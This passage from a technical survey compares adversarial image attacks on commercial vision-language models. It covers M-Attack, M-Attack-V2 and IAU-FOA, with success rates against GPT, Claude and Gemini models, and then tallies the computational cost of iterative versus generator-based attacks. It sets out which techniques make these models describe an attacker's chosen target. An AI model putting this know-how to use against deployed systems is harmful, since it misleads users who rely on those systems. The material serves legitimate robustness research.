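AnyAttack far outperformed AttackVLM in 2024, but M-Attack and its successors have since overtaken it. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, which uses four CLIP encoders, averages gradients from ten crops at each step, and adds images similar to the target as further references.

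FOA-Attack (2025) matches features of both small patches and the whole image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends it into IAU-FOA, which also varies brightness and colour during the attack. IAU-FOA uses three CLIP encoders, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2.

The table combines results from these two studies, both with a budget of 16 levels. The first three columns of figures use 100 image pairs and a threshold of 0.3. The last column averages results over six commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, using 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5.

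| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Six models, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack (generator) | 28% | 19% | 31% | 0.6% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% | 34.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 44% | 45% | 87% | 39.7% |
| MPCAttack | 48% | 38% | 98% | 58.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% | 53.7% |
| IAU-FOA | not tested | not tested | not tested | 75.0% |

All the per-image attacks in the table beat AnyAttack on every measure, though the size of their lead is uncertain. On GPT-4o with a threshold of 0.5, AnyAttack scored 8.2% in the M-Attack study but 0.8% in the MPCAttack study. M-Attack's scores in the two studies were close, at 61.4% and 57.6%, so the tenfold difference is probably not due to the judge. The very low scores for AnyAttack may come from how the later researchers ran it.

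The results also don't show that generators are inherently worse. M-Attack optimises each image, but it also differs from AnyAttack in its crops and surrogate encoders. AttackVLM optimises each image too, and it did much worse than AnyAttack. A fairer test would train a generator with M-Attack's crops and encoders.

The order of the leading per-image attacks is less certain, because two groups each found their own method ahead. When Zhao, Li and colleagues gave their M-Attack-V2 the two extra encoders that MPCAttack uses, it reached 73% on GPT-6 Astra, 25 points above MPCAttack. Jia and colleagues also gave both attacks the same encoders, but found their MPCAttack ahead by five points on average.

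### From older commercial models to newer ones

Targeted attacks have become less successful on GPT models and much more successful on Claude models. The table compares results from different studies. For M-Attack, the newer models are GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For MPCAttack, they are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

| Attack and threshold | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
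|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 0.3 | 95% (GPT-4o) → 40% | 78% (2.0) → 87% | 29% (3.5) → 85% |
| MPCAttack, 0.5 | 88.0% (GPT-5) → 31.5% | 78.9% (2.0) → 71.3% | 8.2% (3.5) → 68.3% |

The studies used different target images or judges, so the small changes for Gemini mean little. The changes for GPT and Claude all exceed 50 points, and each model's change is in the same direction for both attacks. The cause is unknown because the companies do not publish their image encoders. A possible explanation is that Claude's newer encoders resemble the public surrogates more closely and GPT's resemble them less.

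Newer attacks have reversed part of the drop in success on GPT models. In August 2026, IAU-FOA succeeded on 55.7% to 61.4% of images on three GPT-5.6 models at a threshold of 0.5. Success still depends on the budget. With changes of at most 4 levels, no attack that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested exceeded 20% on the GPT-6 models, even at the lower threshold.

Reasoning before answering has given little protection. M-Attack scored 94% on OpenAI's o1, and M-Attack-V2 scored 98% on o3. o3 sometimes detected something odd in the image but still described the target. Reasoning in words does not change the features that the image encoder supplies.

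### Whether failed perturbations lack detail

Li, Zhao and colleagues, who developed M-Attack, studied failed examples from AttackVLM, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, a per-image attack on several surrogates. The perturbations resembled uniform noise and showed little recognisable detail. Some of the victim models' descriptions were vague and used words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The researchers concluded that the perturbations lacked the local detail a commercial model needs to recognise the target.

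Vague answers were common only on Gemini 2.0, where they made up 45% to 76% of the failures, depending on the attack. They made up 6% to 21% on GPT-4o and 11% to 29% on Claude 3.5. The explanation is hard to disprove from the descriptions alone, because it also allows for models that ignore the perturbation altogether.

The ablation shows that cropping the altered image is essential, since most attacks failed without it, but does not show that cropping works by adding detail. Cropping the target image as well should expose the attack to more of the target's local detail, yet it made little difference. Very small crops, covering 10% to 40% of the image, lowered success from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 26% to 0% on Claude 3.5.

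Overfitting explains these results at least as well. The version without crops reached the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but succeeded least often on the commercial models. Random crops force the perturbation to work on many views of the image, much as random resizing does in attacks on classifiers. Using one surrogate instead of three also reduced success by about 40%, as expected if the perturbation relied on features specific to that encoder.

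Earlier evidence also suggests that a perturbation doesn't need visible detail. Zhao, Pang and colleagues examined AttackVLM perturbations that had made an open model give the target description. Neither they nor a captioning model could find any sign of the target in the perturbations. Commercial models may still require more detail than the open models did.

IAU-FOA's ablation supports both explanations. Removing patch matching lowered average success by 16.3 points, which suggests that local features matter. Removing the brightness and colour changes lowered it by 18.0 points, even though these changes add no local detail and only make the perturbation work under more conditions.

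Zhao, Li and colleagues also found that M-Attack's gradients from successive crops were almost at right angles, even where the crops overlapped heavily, so the attack's direction was unstable from one step to the next. When they removed the averaging over ten crops from M-Attack-V2, success fell from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. These drops are only moderately larger than the variation between tests, since the full attack scored 60% on GPT-6 Astra in the main comparison and 68% in the ablation.

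## What each method costs

The fast gradient sign method calculates one gradient per image, while the longest runs that Carlini and Wagner describe calculated 200,000. A trained generator needs no gradients to alter an image, but training it can take millions. Which method takes the least computation therefore depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter and how many different labels they want to produce.

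### Gradient passes per image

Run times depend on hardware and code, so it is easier to compare attacks by counting gradient passes. A gradient pass is a forward pass of an image through the attacked or surrogate model to get the loss, then a backward pass to get the gradient.

| Attack | Gradient passes per image |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| I-FGSM, untargeted, 2026 benchmark | 10 |
| Iterative targeted transfer attacks | 300 |
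| MultiTargeted on CIFAR-10 | 180,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, in the test of loss functions | 200,000 |
| Trained generator | 0 |

The Carlini-Wagner figure comes from 20 values of the constant c with 10,000 iterations each. In 92% of cases, Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations, so a tenth of the computation would usually have given almost the same result. MultiTargeted's figure comes from nine wrong classes, with 20 restarts per class and 1,000 steps per restart. Testing all 999 wrong classes of ImageNet in the same way would take about 20 million gradient passes per image.

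Most generators need one forward pass through their own network for each image, but diffusion-based generators need more. Dual-Flow, by Chen and colleagues, moves the image towards noise in N steps and back in another N, so it runs a large network 2N times. It still needs no gradients from the surrogate while generating the attack.

### Carlini and Wagner's run times

Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact run times because they thought an unfair comparison would be worse than none. Processing hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor (GPU) made their L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster. Their version of FGSM also processed images in parallel, but JSMA and their own L0 and L-infinity attacks did not.

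Carlini and Wagner reported that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically roughly 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though only about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their L0 attack was roughly 2 to 10 times slower than a version of JSMA that they had sped up 50-fold. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, so they considered all of them fast enough for a real attacker.

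These ratios are far smaller than the pass counts suggest. Also, 200,000 gradient passes in five minutes is about 670 per second, which was probably too fast for Inception v3 on a 2016 GPU. The main comparison may therefore have used shorter runs than the test of loss functions.

Speed matters more in adversarial training, which attacks every training image again in each epoch (one pass through the training set). FGSM needs 50,000 gradient passes per epoch to attack CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An attack that needs 200,000 passes per image would take ten billion. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a fast generator could speed up this training. However, the model changes throughout training, so the generator would need regular updates too.

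JSMA uses most of its computation to score pairs of pixel values. Each step needs only two gradients, one for the target's logit and one for the sum of all the logits, but JSMA then scores every pair, about 2^36 of them for an Inception v3 image. Carlini and Wagner attribute the resulting limit to the amount of computation, though researchers sometimes describe it as a memory limit. Memory could also be a problem, since a full table of single-precision scores would take about 290 gigabytes. Searching single values instead of pairs would avoid both problems, but Carlini and Wagner found that this sharply reduced JSMA's success.

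### Several gradient passes in one iteration

Many transfer attacks average the gradients from several copies of the image before each update, so they need more computation than the number of iterations suggests. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* counts two forward passes per iteration for its own attack, SU, and at least five each for SI (which uses rescaled copies), Admix (which mixes in other images) and EMI (which samples points along the previous gradient). Over 300 iterations, SU needs about 600 forward passes per image and the others at least 1,500 each.

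SU took 2.3 seconds per adversarial example, compared with 2.6 seconds for the attack that places the image on three-dimensional objects. SU's extra computation is worthwhile only in a long run. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, adding SU to the logit attack raised targeted success by about four percentage points after 300 iterations but did not help after 100.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues fixes the number of iterations but not the number of gradients per iteration. An untargeted attack that averages gradients over 20 copies of the input uses 200 gradient passes in ten iterations, while plain I-FGSM uses ten. Some of the differences in success may therefore come from extra computation. A comparison with equal numbers of gradient passes would show how much, although plain I-FGSM might gain little from more iterations because it already overfits to the surrogate.

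Step counts also understate the computation needed for attacks on vision-language models. M-Attack needs three gradient passes per step, one for each CLIP encoder. M-Attack-V2 averages ten crops over four encoders, so it needs about 40 passes per step.

Diffusion models can add even more computation per image. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) timed attacks on two recent NVIDIA GPU models. Its basic attack, which sends the victim model 360 queries per image, was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as DiffAttack and 4.5 to 11.1 times as fast as four other attacks. The only faster attacks were two gradient-sign methods, PI-FGSM and S2I-FGSM.

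### AdvGAN's run-time comparison

Xiao and colleagues report that generating 1,000 adversarial examples took 0.06 seconds with FGSM, more than three hours with an optimisation-based attack, and less than 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN. The AdvGAN figure excludes training, which they acknowledge takes extra time. Their comparison does not include the training time or the settings for the optimisation-based attack.

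FGSM's time gives a way to estimate what those settings might have been. It needed 1,000 gradient passes, so each took about 0.00006 seconds, presumably because the GPU processed many images at once. At that speed, an optimisation-based attack on 1,000 images would take:

| Gradient passes per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| 300 | 18 seconds |
| 20,000 (20 values of c, 1,000 iterations each) | 20 minutes |
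| 200,000 (20 values of c, 10,000 iterations each) | 3.3 hours |

The reported time of more than three hours fits the longest of these schedules, but it could also come from a shorter one that processed one image at a time. In that case, processing images in parallel would be 10 to 100 times faster, cutting three hours to between 2 and 18 minutes. Either way, the comparison greatly overstates the time an optimisation-based attack needs.

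AdvGAN's time per image is more plausible, because a small generator's forward pass should be faster than a forward and backward pass through a classifier. *GENADA* (2026), a study of attacks on time series, also found that trained generators produced adversarial examples fastest.

### When a generator pays off

A generator becomes cheaper than an iterative attack once it has saved as many gradient passes as its training used:

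break-even number of images = gradient passes in training / gradient passes per image for the iterative attack

Naseer and colleagues trained each TTP generator for 20 epochs on 50,000 images, with one augmented copy of each image. That makes 2 million gradient passes through the surrogate for each target class. An iterative attack with 300 passes per image would reach that total after about 6,700 images, so the generator saves computation only if the attacker wants to give the same label to more images than that.

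This estimate leaves out the generator's own computation. During training, each of the 2 million images also goes forward and backward through the generator. If that takes as much computation as a gradient pass through the surrogate, the break-even point doubles to about 13,300 images. The 1,300 photographs of the target class add little. Neither they nor the surrogate change during training, so the attacker can calculate the surrogate's outputs for them once and store them.

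Using four surrogates hardly changes the break-even point, because both methods then need four times as many surrogate passes. Shorter training lowers the break-even point a great deal. In an ablation on a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, Naseer and colleagues found that TTP trained for one epoch outperformed GAP and CDA trained for 20. One epoch takes 100,000 gradient passes, as many as an iterative attack would use on about 330 images.

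Measured times suggest a higher break-even point than the pass counts do. Sun and colleagues report that training one TTP generator takes 13.1 hours on an NVIDIA 4090 GPU. At 2.3 seconds per image, SU could produce about 20,500 adversarial examples in that time. The figure from pass counts alone is 3,300, since SU uses about 600 gradient passes per image. The two times may come from different hardware, but the sixfold gap suggests that the generator's own passes and other overheads make up much of the training time.

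### The cost of covering 1,000 targets

For each surrogate, covering every ImageNet class with TTP would take 1,000 generators and 2 billion gradient passes. The generators would start to save computation after about 6.7 million images, spread evenly over the targets. *Everywhere Attack* used four surrogates, so a full comparison with TTP on random targets would have required 4,000 generators. The paper describes this as computationally prohibitive and uses ten published generators instead.

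A generator that takes the target as an input spreads its training over many classes. Sun and colleagues trained GAKer for 20 epochs with 325 photographs for each of 200 target classes. Each altered image needs two gradient passes, because the loss covers both the altered image and the perturbation alone. If each epoch uses every target photograph once, training takes 2.6 million gradient passes. GAKer would then save computation overall after about 8,700 images, or 43 per target.

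Such short epochs are unlikely, because one epoch took a measured 6.6 hours, which would mean processing fewer than three images per second. If each epoch instead covers all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, training takes about 51 million gradient passes. The generator then makes up for this computation after about 171,000 images, or 850 per target, which is still far below TTP's 6,700 per target.

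Sun and colleagues also compared estimated training times for a case in which ImageNet's classes arrive in five groups of 200. C-GSP and ESMA, another generator that takes a label as input, have to be retrained for each group. The table gives the estimates for one NVIDIA 4090.

| Method | Training needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| TTP | 1,000 generators, 13.1 hours each | 13,100 hours |
| ESMA | 5 runs of 20 epochs, 6.8 hours per epoch | 680 hours |
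| C-GSP | 5 runs of 20 epochs, 3.7 hours per epoch | 370 hours |
| GAKer | 1 run of 20 epochs, 6.6 hours per epoch | 132 hours |

TTP takes about a year and a half of continuous computation in total. GAKer takes 1% of that time if it is never retrained, but its targeted success is much lower on the 800 classes missing from its training. A single C-GSP run takes 74 hours, compared with 132 for GAKer. If GAKer were also retrained for each group, it would need 660 hours, nearly twice C-GSP's total.

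### How the goal changes the ranking

For untargeted attacks, gradient-sign methods need by far the least computation unless the attacker has a very large number of images to attack. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trained several untargeted generators for one epoch on the whole ImageNet training set. With one surrogate, that takes about 1.28 million gradient passes per generator, enough for I-FGSM to attack 128,000 images with ten iterations each.

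Training the generator on one RTX 4090 took up to four hours with one surrogate and up to seven with two. With two surrogates and more closely spaced image patches, it took about 25 hours. The paper describes the trained generator as about as fast per image as iterative attacks, or faster, so the saving on each image may be small. A generator makes up for its training after far fewer images when the alternative is an untargeted attack that averages many gradients. If that attack uses 200 gradient passes per image, the break-even point falls from 128,000 images to 6,400.

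Iterative attacks need many more passes per image for targeted transfer than for untargeted transfer, so a single-label generator needs fewer images before it saves passes overall. But an attacker with many target labels may need a generator for each. The table compares the gradient passes for four tasks, using a 10-pass iterative attack for the untargeted task and a 300-pass one for the others. The untargeted generator is the one-epoch version above, and the others are TTP generators with one surrogate.

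| Task | Iterative attack | Generators, including training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, any wrong label | 10,000 | 1.28 million |
| 1,000 images, one chosen label | 300,000 | 2 million |
| 50,000 images, one chosen label | 15 million | 2 million |
| 1,000 images, a random label for each | 300,000 | about 1.3 billion |

The last figure assumes about 630 generators, one for each different label. FGSM could attempt the first task with only 1,000 gradient passes, but it is not a low-compute option for the other three, because a single step rarely produces a chosen label on ImageNet. A GAKer generator would reduce the last task to between 2.6 million and 51 million passes. That is still roughly 9 to 170 times as many as the iterative attack needs, and about four in five of the labels would be classes the generator had not trained on.
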